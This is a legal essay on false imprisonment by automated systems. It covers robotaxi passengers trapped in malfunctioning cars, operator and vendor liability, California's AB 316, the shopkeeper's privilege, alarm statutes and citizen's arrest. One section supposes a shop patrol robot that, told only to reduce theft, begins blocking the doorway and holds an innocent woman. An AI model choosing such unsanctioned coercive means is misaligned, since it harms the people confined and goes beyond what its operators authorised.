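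The passengers could hardly have got out of the car while it was moving, and in the Noguchi case the Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals (1982) accepted that a moving car can be a place of confinement. But a claim for false imprisonment would fail for lack of intent, because nobody at Waymo wanted the car to go through the cones or knew that it would. Negligence fits much better, though Slade would have to show real harm. He described "a bit of PTSD". American courts are wary of negligence claims for distress without physical injury, but many allow them if the person was in immediate physical danger, as Slade may well have been.

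Records show seven such cases on Bay Area roads in a single day that month. That number would not make it certain, or even likely, that any particular rider would end up among the cones, so it wouldn't make the next case false imprisonment, though it would be strong evidence of negligence against a company that changed nothing. Waymo, however, recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars and restricted its use of freeways.

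Mike Johns's ride is a closer case, because the company found out about the problem while he was still in the car. Johns was on his way to the Phoenix airport when his Waymo began driving in circles around a parking lot. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) reports that, by Johns's account, the car circled eight times and the problem took five to seven minutes to solve. A support agent told him over the car's speakers that she could not control the car but was "trying to pull it over", and that he should use his app. Johns, who says he nearly missed his flight, suspected that he was talking to a bot. The first few circles were plainly an accident. Whether the later ones could be more than an accident depends on what an operator must do once it knows about the problem.

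### Knowing and not releasing

Under section 45 of the Second Restatement, someone who has a duty to release a person confines them if he refuses to do so, intending to keep them confined. Ohio's Supreme Court relied on that section in *Bennett v. Ohio Department of Rehabilitation & Correction* (1991), where the state had held a prisoner for about six months after his sentence ran out. The court decided that a defendant can be liable if he intentionally keeps someone confined after he knows the original legal justification has ended. Confinement that starts with a malfunction, like confinement that starts with a lawful sentence, becomes wrongful when the defendant knows he should let the person out and chooses not to.

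A robotaxi company almost certainly has a duty to let its riders out, because it took them in and controls the car, much as Sanford controlled the only boat in *Whittaker v. Sanford*. Johns would have trouble showing that the company refused to let him out. By his account, the support agent had no way to stop the car and was trying to get it to pull over, and being unable to do something is not the same as refusing to do it. The answer would change if she had a stop button and would not press it until he agreed to pay for some damage. A company that gives its support staff no way to stop a car has arguably designed its service badly, but that would be a negligence claim, and the only harm Johns could point to was nearly missing his flight.

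Section 45 has no time limit in minutes, so an operator presumably gets a reasonable time to act. A remote worker's knowledge normally counts as the company's knowledge, but an alert that nobody has read probably does not. That would give operators a reason to ignore alerts, because an operator that never reads them never refuses anybody. Negligence law corrects this only where someone gets hurt.

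An English claimant has a harder time suing over a refusal to release someone. The majority in *Iqbal* held that failing to let a person out is not false imprisonment unless the person has a right to be released and the defendant owes them a duty to do it. The striking prison officers owed their duty to work to their employer, not to Iqbal. Lady Justice Smith gave the example of a prisoner who hears another calling from his cell, has the key available, and ignores him, but is not liable. A prison governor who keeps someone past the end of his sentence is liable, even if he miscalculated the date in good faith. Lord Justice Sullivan, dissenting, agreed that a passing stranger need not open a cage, but he was not persuaded that the striking officers were in that position.

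A robotaxi rider at her destination resembles the prisoner whose sentence has ended, since she has a right to leave and the company owes her a duty. But an older Court of Appeal judgment in *Herd v Weardale*, the case of the miner who wanted to come up early, supports the company. Lord Justice Buckley wrote that an employer who left a miner underground for an extra hour after his shift would break the contract but would not imprison him. If the car's doors are locked, the company can't easily rely on that reasoning, because it locked them. If the doors open but the car has stopped somewhere too dangerous to get out, an English company has a much better argument that it didn't imprison her.

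Doug Fulop's experience in January 2026 is harder to classify. He spent about six minutes stuck in a robotaxi while a man attacked it. If the car stayed where it was because its software would not drive with a person standing so close, then it did not malfunction. It followed a rule the operator chose to avoid running people over. A remote worker who watched and left the car there would know that Fulop could not safely get out. That knowledge can amount to intent, even if the worker badly wanted him to be safe.

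The company's best reply is that the attacker confined Fulop. Section 35 requires boundaries "fixed by the actor", and the attacker created the danger outside the car. A court would probably accept this and treat the company's failure to drive away as a question of negligence. It would be much less sympathetic if the company had also kept the doors locked when Fulop saw a chance to run, because the company would then have set the boundary itself. The company would need a defence such as necessity, meaning that it did a lesser harm to prevent a greater and imminent one.

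### When nobody told the machine to do it

Suppose a shop gives a patrol robot a general instruction to reduce theft. Nobody tells it to hold anyone. After a few weeks it starts standing in the doorway when it suspects a customer of stealing, because customers who can't leave tend to put things back. It keeps one woman in the shop for 15 minutes, though she did nothing wrong. She is unhurt. The robot was pursuing a goal, but no human meant to confine her.

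This worry is plausible. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to become increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if a human performed them, and propose designing them to obey the law. Their paper concerns agents that work on computers, but a robot's software can also choose its own means. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point out that current systems generate plans and intermediate goals that nobody specified in advance. On a strict reading of section 35, the woman in the shop would recover nothing.

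The simplest way to help her is to treat the robot as the shop's tool, so that whatever it does is the shop's act. Air Canada resisted this argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay $812.02, according to *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on this subject.

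Unlike Moffatt, who didn't have to show that anyone intended to mislead him, the woman has to show intent. Calling the robot a tool makes its movements the shop's movements, but it doesn't show that the shop acted with intent. If a hammer slips out of a builder's hand and hits someone, the injury is an accident even though the hammer is his tool.

Gervais and Nay avoid this problem by treating intent in law as a device for allocating responsibility, which courts routinely infer or impute, rather than as a report of someone's mental state. For example, when computers conclude a contract with no human watching, the decision to deploy the system counts as the intention to be bound. By the same reasoning, a shop that deploys a robot to stop suspected thieves from leaving has intended to confine whoever the robot stops. The reasoning is weaker if the shop asked the robot only to reduce theft.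 But contract law lets people rely on appearances because trade would be difficult otherwise, and a confined shopper has not relied on anything.

Another approach borrows from employment law, where the doctrine of respondeat superior makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it forbade them. In Limpus v London General Omnibus Co (1862), a bus company was liable for a driver who had cut in front of a rival's bus against written instructions. By analogy, it would not matter that nobody told the robot to block the door.

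The analogy with employment fails because an employer answers for a wrong that the employee has committed. A robot is not a legal person and cannot commit one, so a court would have to pretend that it had. The operator could also object that it would lose a protection that ordinary employers have. An employer usually escapes liability if its employee was off on business of his own, but a patrol robot seems to have no business of its own.

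*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), proposes a more direct solution, in which the law would either presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions or hold the people behind the programs to a standard of reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that where the law requires proof of what a person actually had in mind, it does so mainly to protect human freedom and to avoid frightening people out of innocent conduct, and that software has no freedom to protect. They also argue that replacing a human agent with a machine should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

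Only the proposal's presumption of intent helps the woman in the shop. Its other half, a standard of reasonable care, is the standard of negligence, and negligence law doesn't protect someone whose confinement did her no harm. But as Ayres and Balkin word it, the presumption goes too far. Lady Justice Smith's security guard is not liable for locking an office that he believed was empty. Under the presumption, the operator of a robot that locked the same office would be liable, because it is foreseeable that someone might be working late. To support the general idea that the law ascribes intentions, Ayres and Balkin cite a Restatement comment about people who know that a result is certain or nearly so, which is a much narrower group. They apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, where the intent rules have different purposes, and not to detention.

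A narrower version would answer most of these objections. The court could ask what a jury would infer if a human guard had behaved as the robot did. A guard who moves to stay between a customer and the only door evidently means to keep her in, while a guard who locks a dark office with someone inside does not. Juries already infer intent from conduct because they can't observe it directly. The operator would then be in the same position as if it had employed a person. Still, no court is bound to do this, and a cautious judge might leave the change to the legislature.

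Any scheme that looks for a human behind the machine faces the objection that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable responsible human, as Shruti Rajagopalan notes in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She doesn't conclude that the software should become a legal person. In her account, legal personality worked for corporations, Hindu idols and rivers because the law could find, question and replace the human officeholders behind them. The problem is smaller for a robot in a shop than for an anonymous program online, because someone pays for the premises and can be traced.

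In practice the gap may also be short-lived. Once an employee sees the robot blocking the woman's way and leaves it there, the claim against the shop can rest on the employee's intention, without any theory of machine intention.

### Owner, operator, remote worker and vendor

Several people can be liable for the same confinement, and the person held can usually sue all of them. The operator is the obvious defendant, because it sets the rules and employs the remote workers. The term can be confusing, though. As Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks* explains, California's Vehicle Code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat as whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". William Widen, a law professor, worries that a passenger who can end the ride by tapping a button might have enough control to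 share the blame for a crash. Waymo told the publication that passengers would not take on responsibility for injury or damage that the vehicle caused. In a detention claim, the button matters mostly as a way out, and being able to press it doesn't make the rider responsible for her own confinement.

An owner who hires someone else to run the machines, like the Atlanta apartment complex with its robot dogs, may still be liable for what they do. People who hire independent contractors are normally not liable for the contractors' wrongs, but many American courts make an exception for security. In Dupree v. Piggly Wiggly (1976), a Texas appeals court held that a store was liable for a guard's intentional wrongs even though it had hired him through an outside agency. A business that chooses to protect its property by stopping members of the public should be responsible for how that is done, and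 it's hard to see why this would change if the agency sent a robot.

The exception has limits. It makes the store liable for the guard's intentional wrongs, so it may not apply if the robot simply broke down. An owner who only rents out a building or a car, and has no say in whom the machine stops, has little in common with the store.

A remote worker who deliberately keeps someone locked in is personally liable unless a privilege covers her, and her employer's instructions are generally no defence. Few people would sue her, since the employer is also liable and has more money. A worker who could only watch, or who was trying to help but lacked the controls to do so, has done nothing wrong.

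The vendor's main exposure is product liability, which makes a seller liable for defects in a product's manufacture, design, or instructions and warnings. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so they did not apply the strictest form of this liability to it. Gervais and Nay report that courts in recent AI cases, including one against the chatbot company Character Technologies, have increasingly looked at how the product was designed. A gate or a car is a product in any case. But product liability compensates people for injury and damaged property, not for the loss of liberty itself. It would help a diabetic rider who collapsed because a robotaxi had no manual door release, but not the shopper who only lost ten minutes.

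Under section 45A of the Second Restatement, a vendor can also be liable for the imprisonment itself if it instigates or participates in the unlawful confinement. A company that only sells a gate has probably not participated in what the store does with it. A company that runs the software on its own servers and decides minute by minute which customers the gate should hold is much more likely to be liable. The store and the vendor may agree by contract which of them will pay, but that agreement does not bind the shopper.

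### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bar applies to vendors as well as operators. The bill's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical surroundings, which covers a robotaxi. A gate that works out from camera footage who has paid would probably qualify too, but one that only checks a receipt's barcode against a list may not, because it arguably infers nothing.

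California's ban on the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously was largely a precaution. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI. Amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for the Senate floor. Under the enacted text, a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

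So AB 316 probably doesn't solve the problem of the woman and the patrol robot. Intent to confine her is an element she has to prove, and the committee's analysis is clear that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their case. She could argue that when the shop denies intent, it is in effect claiming that the robot acted on its own, which it may not assert. But the legislature's stated aim was to remove an excuse, not to make cases easier to prove. The statute is more useful to someone like Slade, whose negligence claim would not require proof of intent.

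### When the police give the order

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, normally doesn't apply to private companies, but a company's detention of someone can count as the government's act if the police are sufficiently involved. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court treated railways' drug and alcohol tests as government searches because the government had encouraged and taken part in them. Federal rules allowed the railways to test some workers but did not order them to do so. Lower courts often consider whether officials knew of the private conduct and went along with it, and whether the private party meant to help the police or had its own reasons.

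If a robotaxi company stops a car because a rider is smashing the screen, and then calls the police, the stop is normally a private act because the company had its own reasons for it. If an officer tells the company to keep the rider inside until police arrive, the confinement from then on is very likely the government's act. The officer needs the same legal grounds as if he were holding the rider himself, and a court may exclude evidence obtained without them. The company may also face a federal civil rights claim for acting jointly with the police, although some states protect people who help an officer at his request. A standing arrangement, such as a portal through which police can ask for a car to be stopped, falls between these two cases. Each request makes the stop look more like police action, as does a company policy of always agreeing.

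*Reconsidering Two US Constitutional Doctrines* (2024), a book chapter about the Fourth Amendment and robots, argues that the amendment should bind private companies too, because eighteenth-century America had no modern police forces and private people often carried out searches and arrests. The courts have not accepted this. The change is also less needed for detention, because the person held can already sue for false imprisonment. That claim descends from trespass, and the chapter notes that private people who searched or seized on their own authority risked being sued for trespass.

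Influence can also run from the company to the police. In *Davidson v Chief Constable of North Wales* (1994), discussed in *Iqbal*, a store detective told a constable that she had seen shoplifting, and he made an arrest. She was wrong, but the Court of Appeal held that she had not imprisoned anyone, because she had only given information and the constable had made his own decision. She could have been liable if she had directed or pressed him to make the arrest.

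An operator whose system sends the police a video clip and a location is therefore fairly safe legally in England, even if the software has misread the clip. An automatic message that reads "please arrest the passenger" is riskier. Neither rule covers the time before the police arrive. If the company keeps the doors locked during that time without a request from an officer, the confinement is the company's own act and needs its own legal privilege.

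## The shopkeeper's privilege and its reasonableness tests

If a store intended its exit gate to detain a customer, its most promising defense is the shopkeeper's privilege. Courts and legislatures developed this privilege mainly in the twentieth century because the older law held merchants liable for reasonable mistakes.

### The merchant's dilemma

At common law, a private person could arrest someone for a misdemeanor only if it was a breach of the peace committed in front of him, and ordinary shoplifting was not. An owner could also pursue a thief immediately and use reasonable force to recover his goods, but he had to be right about the theft. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Gortarez v. Smitty's Super Valu, Inc.* (1984) describes how this left a shopkeeper to choose between letting a suspect leave with the goods and stopping her, which made him liable for damages if she was innocent, however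 good his reasons for suspecting her.

Courts began to recognize a privilege to detain suspected shoplifters before legislatures did. *Collyer v. S. H. Kress & Co.*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1936, arose from a detention on Christmas Eve in a crowded Oakland department store. A store detective, her assistant and a customer said they saw a 70-year-old man put several items in his overcoat pockets. Staff led him towards an upstairs room, and when he balked, the detective threatened to call the police. They held him for about twenty minutes before officers arrested him. A jury acquitted him of theft, and he won $1,500 for false imprisonment.

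The Supreme Court reversed that judgment. It held that a person with probable cause to believe that someone is about to injure his person or property may detain the suspect, as long as the detention is reasonable. The court added that the rule should be different if the suspected offence is against a third party.

Similarly, under section 120A of the Second Restatement, someone who reasonably believes that another person has wrongfully taken goods on his premises, or has not paid cash for goods or services there, may hold that person on the premises for as long as a reasonable investigation takes. According to the comments, the privilege still applies if he is reasonably mistaken about the person's guilt.

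Most of the law is now in state statutes, some of them older than section 120A. In Arizona's statute, subsection C allows a merchant with reasonable cause to detain a suspect in a reasonable manner and for a reasonable time, while subsection D makes reasonable cause a defence, with no mention of manner or time. The trial judge in *Gortarez* apparently thought that reasonable cause was therefore enough, but the Arizona Supreme Court held that a store must also show a proper purpose, a reasonable manner and a reasonable time. Both subsections remain in the Arizona Legislature's *Shoplifting; detaining suspect; defense to wrongful detention*, so subsection D is still misleading when read alone.

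### Reasonable cause

A merchant can detain a customer on a mistaken suspicion, but the suspicion must be based on facts. In *Coblyn v. Kennedy's Inc* (Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, 1971), Marius Coblyn, who was 70, had bought a sport coat at a Boston store. On his way out, he took his own ascot from his pocket and tied it around his neck. An employee stopped him outside, asked where he had got the scarf, firmly grasped his arm and told him he had better go back and see the manager. The salesman then confirmed that the ascot belonged to Coblyn. The upset caused a heart attack, and a jury awarded him $12,500.

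The store argued that Goss needed only an honest and strong suspicion. The court upheld the verdict, reasoning that this test would let a shopkeeper hold people on a hunch and give him more power than a police officer. The facts must be enough to satisfy a reasonably prudent person. This prudent-person test is fairly easy to apply to a gate or a robot, because it doesn't depend on whether a machine can suspect anybody. The store has to show what it knew about the particular customer, and the fact that the system flagged her is weak evidence unless somebody can explain why it did.

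It is less clear how much a store must check before it acts. In *Gortarez*, 16-year-old Ernest Gortarez picked up a 59-cent vaporizer, a car air freshener, and asked a clerk if he could pay for it at the front. The clerk, who had a "hunch" that he wouldn't, followed Gortarez and his cousin through the store, at times seeing them only from the shoulders up, and watched them leave through an unattended checkout without paying. Gortarez had left the vaporizer in a basket at that checkout, where nobody looked. The Arizona Supreme Court accepted that the store had reasonable cause, although it thought the question might be close, and said that the extent of the store's investigation is part of the test.

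The Texas Supreme Court demanded less in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Resendez* (1998, on FindLaw). A guard saw Lucia Resendez eat from a bag of peanuts with a Wal-Mart price sticker, put the empty bag under a rose bush and leave without paying. He stopped her in the parking lot. She said she had bought the peanuts the day before at another Wal-Mart and could produce the receipt. She went back inside with him, and ten to fifteen minutes later a police officer arrived and arrested her. A jury awarded her $100,000 for false imprisonment, but the Supreme Court gave judgment for Wal-Mart. It held that the guard had reasonable cause and that the privilege did not require him to check her story.

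Refusing to show a receipt is weaker evidence of theft than eating the merchandise. Consumer Ed (2018), the Georgia government's consumer advice site, says that receipt checks are generally voluntary and that staff may not detain a customer just for declining one. A receipt gate does the opposite, holding the customer until she shows a receipt. It is plausible that a missing receipt makes theft probable when someone is carrying a full bag of groceries, but much less plausible when she is carrying nothing.

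If the facts are undisputed, a judge usually decides whether they amount to reasonable cause. If they are disputed, a jury resolves them first. Good camera footage and gate logs may therefore let judges decide more of these cases without a jury. Having a judge decide would have helped Wal-Mart in the trial court, but not the store in *Coblyn*.

### A permitted purpose

The privilege lets a store detain a suspect to find out what happened. Arizona's statute allows detention only for questioning the suspect or summoning a police officer, and in *Gortarez* there was no evidence that the store did either. Its security guard, Daniel Gibson, seized Gortarez's cousin, Albert Hernandez, put Hernandez's arms on the car and searched him without asking for the vaporizer. The court said that, at best for the store, a jury could decide whether the staff had meant to question anyone or call the police.

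The privilege therefore does not cover holding someone as a punishment or to extract something from them. In *Moffatt v. Buffums, Inc* (1937), the California Court of Appeal held that an employer could not forcibly detain a worker to make her confess to an earlier theft. The detective in *Collyer* was allowed to ask for a signed admission, but she was asking about goods the man still had on him.

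The requirement that a store detain someone only to investigate is a problem for a gate that simply stays shut. The store is investigating if the gate alerts an attendant, who comes over and checks the customer's bag against the store's records, but if nobody comes, it is only keeping her there. A gate meant to make people give up and pay has the wrong purpose even if most of the people it stops are thieves.

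### A reasonable manner

Under a comment to section 120A, a merchant may use reasonable force to detain someone, but should normally ask the person to stay first. He can skip the request only if there is no time or it would obviously be futile. Force likely to cause serious bodily harm is never privileged just to hold someone for investigation, but the merchant may use it if the suspect resists and he needs it to defend himself.

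The guard in *Gortarez* didn't ask anyone to stay. When Gortarez saw the guard searching Hernandez, he ran around the car and pushed the guard away. The guard put him in a choke hold until he stopped struggling, and Gortarez needed medical treatment. There was testimony that the hold continued after Gortarez had told the staff that the vaporizer was still in the store. The Arizona Supreme Court thought the evidence would probably have supported a finding that the detention was unreasonable as a matter of law, and it ordered a new trial. Chief Justice Holohan dissented, pointing out that the guard was first rough with Hernandez, who wasn't suing, and that nobody had touched Gortarez before he intervened. The majority answered that a jury could find that seizing Hernandez, the driver, had also kept his passenger, Gortarez, there.

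Less violent conduct can be unreasonable too. The *Coblyn* court did not have to decide the point but observed that grabbing an elderly man in public without explaining who was stopping him or why could be an unreasonable way to detain him. Courts disagree about insults. According to Prosser's leading textbook, quoted in *Gortarez*, a merchant loses the privilege if he insults or bullies the suspect or accuses him publicly. The California court in *Collyer* refused to consider the claim that the detective had called the man a thief and a skunk.

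Minnesota has written some of this into its statute. According to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a merchant must promptly tell the person why he is holding them, may not interrogate them against their will, and must call the police if the detained person asks. A gate with no screen and no staff nearby would fail at least the first of these requirements. Elsewhere, a gate that closes before anyone has spoken to the customer skips the request to stay, although a judge might not regard a closed gate as force.

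### A reasonable time

Courts have accepted detentions of about twenty minutes in *Collyer* and ten to fifteen in *Resendez*. In *Resendez*, the Texas court mentioned earlier decisions approving detentions of five to ten minutes. Minnesota limits detention to one hour, unless the merchant is waiting to hand the person over to the police or for a child's parent or guardian.

These numbers are only a rough guide, because the Restatement allows a merchant the time necessary for a reasonable investigation. In both *Collyer* and *Resendez*, someone had called the police or was questioning the suspect during the detention. A shopper who spends the same fifteen minutes behind a gate because the only attendant is on a break has a much stronger claim. Automation may also shorten the time that a court will accept. If the store's software can find a customer's payment in two seconds, a ten-minute investigation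 is hard to justify.

The Texas court held in *Resendez* that a store's internal policies do not define how far it may go in detaining someone, but some Georgia judges have let juries consider such policies as evidence of what is reasonable. If an operator tells its staff to release everyone within three minutes, a Georgia plaintiff might therefore use that instruction against it.

### On or near the premises

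The Restatement and the Arizona statute allow detention "on the premises". The Massachusetts statute in *Coblyn* also covers the immediate vicinity, and Tennessee's covers detention off the premises. Courts have not been strict about parking lots. The stops in *Gortarez* and *Resendez* both happened in one, and neither decision depended on the location. In most states, the operator of a patrol robot that follows a suspect out of the lot and corners him two streets away would probably need to rely on citizen's arrest instead of the privilege.

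### California, New York and Texas

The three statutes share the same basic idea, but they differ in who may use them and what they protect against.

| | California Penal Code 490.5(f) | New York General Business Law 218 | Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code 124.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may detain | Merchants, theater owners and library employees | Owners of stores and cinemas, their authorized staff and agents, and police | Any person |
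| Suspicion | Probable cause: theft of merchandise or library materials, or recording in a cinema | Reasonable grounds: theft of merchandise, possession of a tool for defeating security tags, or recording in a cinema | Reasonable belief: theft or attempted theft of property |
| Purpose | Investigation | Investigation or questioning | Investigating who owns the property |
| Place | Not specified, but the goods must come from the premises | On the premises or in the immediate vicinity | Not specified |
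| Time | Reasonable | Long enough for the person to make or refuse a statement, and for the store to check with its staff and records | Reasonable |
| Force | Reasonable nondeadly force for self-protection or to prevent escape or loss of property | Reasonable manner | Reasonable manner |

California's version, as published by FindLaw, is the most explicit about force. New York's section, *Defense of lawful detention* (New York State Senate, 2014), is a defence to claims of false arrest, false imprisonment, defamation, assault, trespass and invasion of civil rights. A store that qualifies can therefore defeat several claims at once, including a defamation claim over a gate that flashed red in front of the customer's neighbours. Texas has the shortest and broadest text. Courts call it a shopkeeper's privilege, but its wording is not restricted to shopkeepers.

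### When an alarm supplies the cause

Several states have gone further and allowed a machine's signal to count as reasonable cause. Under Georgia law, the automatic activation of an antishoplifting device as a person leaves the store, or a protected area inside it, "shall constitute reasonable cause" to detain that person (FindLaw, *Georgia Code Title 51. Torts § 51-7-61*, 2024). The rule applies only if the store has posted a clear and visible notice that it uses such a device. The store must still detain the person in a reasonable manner, and only for long enough to find out why the device went off.

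A store doesn't lose this protection because its own mistake set off the alarm. In *Estes v. Jack Eckerd Corp* (Georgia Court of Appeals, 1987), Maxine Estes paid for her shopping at a drugstore and set off a buzzer on her way out. The manager looked through her bag, found a receipt for everything, and discovered that nobody had deactivated the tag on a bottle of shampoo. He said he had explained and apologised, but she said he had accused her of shoplifting and grabbed the bag. The jury found for the store, and the appeals court agreed that it made no difference to reasonable cause whether an employee's carelessness had set off the alarm. The test was whether the method and length of the detention were reasonable.

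The court compared the alarm to valid legal process, such as a warrant, which protects the person relying on it even if the underlying accusation is unfounded. The comparison is not very convincing, since a magistrate considers the evidence before issuing a warrant and an alarm involves no such review. A better justification is that the intrusion is small, because someone looks in a bag, finds the tag and lets the customer go.

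The same court applied the rule again in *Mitchell v. Walmart Stores, Inc.* (1996). When the alarm sounded, a guard grabbed Edith Mitchell's shopping bag, told her to step back inside, and ran each item through the detector for ten or fifteen minutes until he found one with a security tag still attached. He never touched her or accused her of theft, and she lost without a trial. The court noted that she knew of nothing suggesting the detector was faulty, so a store that keeps using a detector it knows is broken might fare worse in court. In *Estes*, however, the trial judge excluded evidence of earlier incidents involving other customers, and the appeals court approved.

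An alarm justifies only a limited response. In *Lillie Mae Mays v. Fred's, Inc* (Tennessee Court of Appeals, 2000), a shopper who had bought a flashlight and batteries set off the detector four times. Employees kept her in a back room for about thirty minutes and searched her purse, then the police took over and a female officer strip-searched her. The incident lasted about two hours, and a sticker on the bottom of her shoe turned out to have set off the alarm. The court accepted that the alarm gave the store probable cause, but said that this did not settle the store's liability and that reasonable people could disagree about the detention and the strip search. The store won because, on the evidence, its manager had only given the police information.

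Like Georgia's rule, section 812.015 of the Florida Senate's *Theft, Robbery, and Related Crimes* (2025) makes the activation of a device reasonable cause to detain someone if the store has posted sufficient notice, and it limits the detention to a reasonable inquiry into the alarm. A merchant who takes a suspected thief into custody must also call the police to the scene immediately. It isn't obvious whether a two-minute bag check after an alarm counts as custody, but the immunity depends on complying with every requirement of the subsection, so a careful store would call the police as soon as the check fails to explain the alarm.

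The two statutes differ most in what they count as a device. Georgia's covers a mechanism for detecting the removal of "specially marked or tagged merchandise". Software that uses cameras to identify who has paid doesn't detect tags, so in Georgia its alert probably doesn't supply cause automatically, and the store would have to prove reasonable cause in the ordinary way. Florida's definition also includes electronic or digital imaging, security video and cash register records. A Florida store could therefore argue that a camera system's alert, or a mismatch between the video and the cash register records, is an activation of the device. This argument is plausible but untested. However, a video recording doesn't normally "activate" when someone walks out, and a gate that stays closed to anyone without a receipt hasn't detected the removal of anything.

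FindLaw (2024) and Justia's *Detention of persons suspected of unlawful use and/or removal of theft detection* (2023) show that Arkansas and Rhode Island have similar rules, which also require notice. In all four states the alarm supplies only the cause for detention. The owner or operator, or an agent or employee, must detain the customer, and somebody has to decide how to approach her, look for the reason for the alarm, and let her go once it is clear. The statutes assume that a person will do these things, as an employee did in *Estes*, *Mitchell* and *Mays*. It is harder to say whether a self-locking gate can fit that wording, or how often the system may be wrong.

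### Theft, taxis, landlords and safety

A robotaxi company would have trouble using the statutory privilege in California. The Penal Code defines a merchant as someone who runs premises for the retail sale of goods, and a taxi sells rides. The legislature has extended the privilege to other businesses by name. Section 490.5 itself covers libraries and theaters, and according to Public.law's *Penal Code section 490.6*, an amusement park employee may detain a visitor if the employee has probable cause to believe the visitor is breaking lawful park rules. A judge would probably infer that a business missing from these provisions doesn't have the privilege.

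The company's better argument is *Collyer*, because the rule in that case protects anyone's property. It could cover stopping a rider who is about to rip out the car's screen, but it would not cover stopping one who is throwing bottles at cyclists, because that offence is against other people. A judge could also decide that a statute has replaced the *Collyer* privilege, because the California Supreme Court later described it as one that the legislature had since enacted. However, Justia's *CACI No. 1409. Common Law Right to Detain for Investigation* shows that California's model jury instructions still treat the common-law right separately.

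Transport companies have had some protection elsewhere. The court in *Coblyn* cited a suit against a steamship company as one of its cases for the old common-law defence. Florida's statute lets a transit agency's employees and agents detain people for fare evasion, but it covers only vehicles run by, or under contract to, public bodies. The Restatement's reference to unpaid services might extend to a taxi fare if a court treated the car as premises. That would rarely help a robotaxi company, since it normally charges the rider's card through an app.

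New York is likely to be stricter. A 1984 decision there, published by Leagle, called section 218 "special-interest" legislation for retail stores, so courts seem unlikely to extend it to landlords or taxis. Texas would be easier for both because any person may detain a suspected thief, but the suspicion must be of theft, so a rider who vandalises a seat would not qualify.

Georgia now has the most useful statute for a landlord. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 479* (2021), which repealed the state's law on citizen's arrest, allows the owner of any business operating on its own property to detain someone on reasonable grounds to believe they have committed or attempted theft. The text doesn't require the stolen property to belong to the business, so an Atlanta apartment company could probably rely on it to hold a person caught breaking into tenants' cars. Licensed security firms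 have a separate power to detain. Anyone who detains a suspect must release them or contact the police within a reasonable time, and generally may not use force likely to cause death or great bodily harm. However, the separate immunity from lawsuits covers shops, food businesses and people defending themselves or their property, so a landlord would have to argue instead that a detention the statute allows is not unlawful.

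None of these rules covers detaining someone for safety. If a robotaxi keeps a drunk passenger inside because she might walk into traffic, the company is not investigating a theft or anything else. The amusement park provision comes closest, since many park rules are about safety, but it too lets an employee detain a visitor only to investigate. Even if the robotaxi company meant well, it would need a different legal justification, such as necessity.

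### England

English law has no shopkeeper's privilege, so store staff can only ask a customer to wait. If she refuses, they must either let her go or arrest her, and they can arrest her for a completed theft only if a theft actually took place. Many Canadian courts have taken a similar view, which, according to Bildfell's *Shopkeeper's Privilege*, leaves shopkeepers liable for detaining customers they reasonably but wrongly believed to be thieves.

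A shop-door alarm has no special legal status in England. If Maxine Estes had bought her shampoo in London, the alarm would have given the manager a good reason to ask to look in her bag. If she had refused and he had kept her there anyway, he would have had to show that the circumstances justified an arrest, and a sign by the door would not have been enough to show that.

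## Citizen's arrest and the duty to hand the person over

A shop detains a customer to find out what happened, whereas someone making a citizen's arrest has already decided that the suspect committed a crime and is taking them into custody for the police. The law is stricter about arrest, and often holds the arrester liable if nobody committed the suspected crime.

### Which mistakes the law forgives

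Under the common law, a private person could arrest someone on reasonable suspicion of a felony, meaning a serious crime, but only if somebody had actually committed that felony. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, reasoned that without a felony there could be no ground for suspecting anyone of it. An English court applied the rule in *Walters v W H Smith & Son* (1914). An arrester with good reasons was therefore not liable for arresting the wrong person, but was liable if the felony had never happened.

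California has kept this rule for felonies and widened the one for lesser offences. Under section 837 of its Penal Code, which appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, a private person may arrest someone on any of three grounds:

1. The person committed or attempted a public offense, which includes a misdemeanor, in the arrester's presence.
2. The person has committed a felony, even if the arrester was not there.
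3. Somebody has in fact committed a felony, and the arrester has reasonable cause to believe it was this person.

In *Cervantez v. J. C. Penney Co.* (1979), the Supreme Court of California established that the first ground is stricter than it looks. Dennis Dahlke, an off-duty police officer working as a store guard, saw Fidel Cervantez's brother-in-law take merchandise into a display shed and come out with a bag Dahlke had not noticed before. Dahlke stopped the two men as they left and found goods with Penney's labels in a bag from another store. Cervantez said his brother-in-law had bought them there. The goods disappeared from the security office before the criminal trial, and the theft charge against Cervantez was dismissed.

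Cervantez sued and lost, because the trial judge told the jury that probable cause was enough to justify the arrest. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment. Dahlke was a private citizen while the store was paying him, so the arrest was lawful only if Cervantez had actually committed an offence in Dahlke's presence. Probable cause would have protected the store if it had only detained Cervantez. The court feared that extending this protection to arrests would erase the difference between a citizen's powers and a police officer's.

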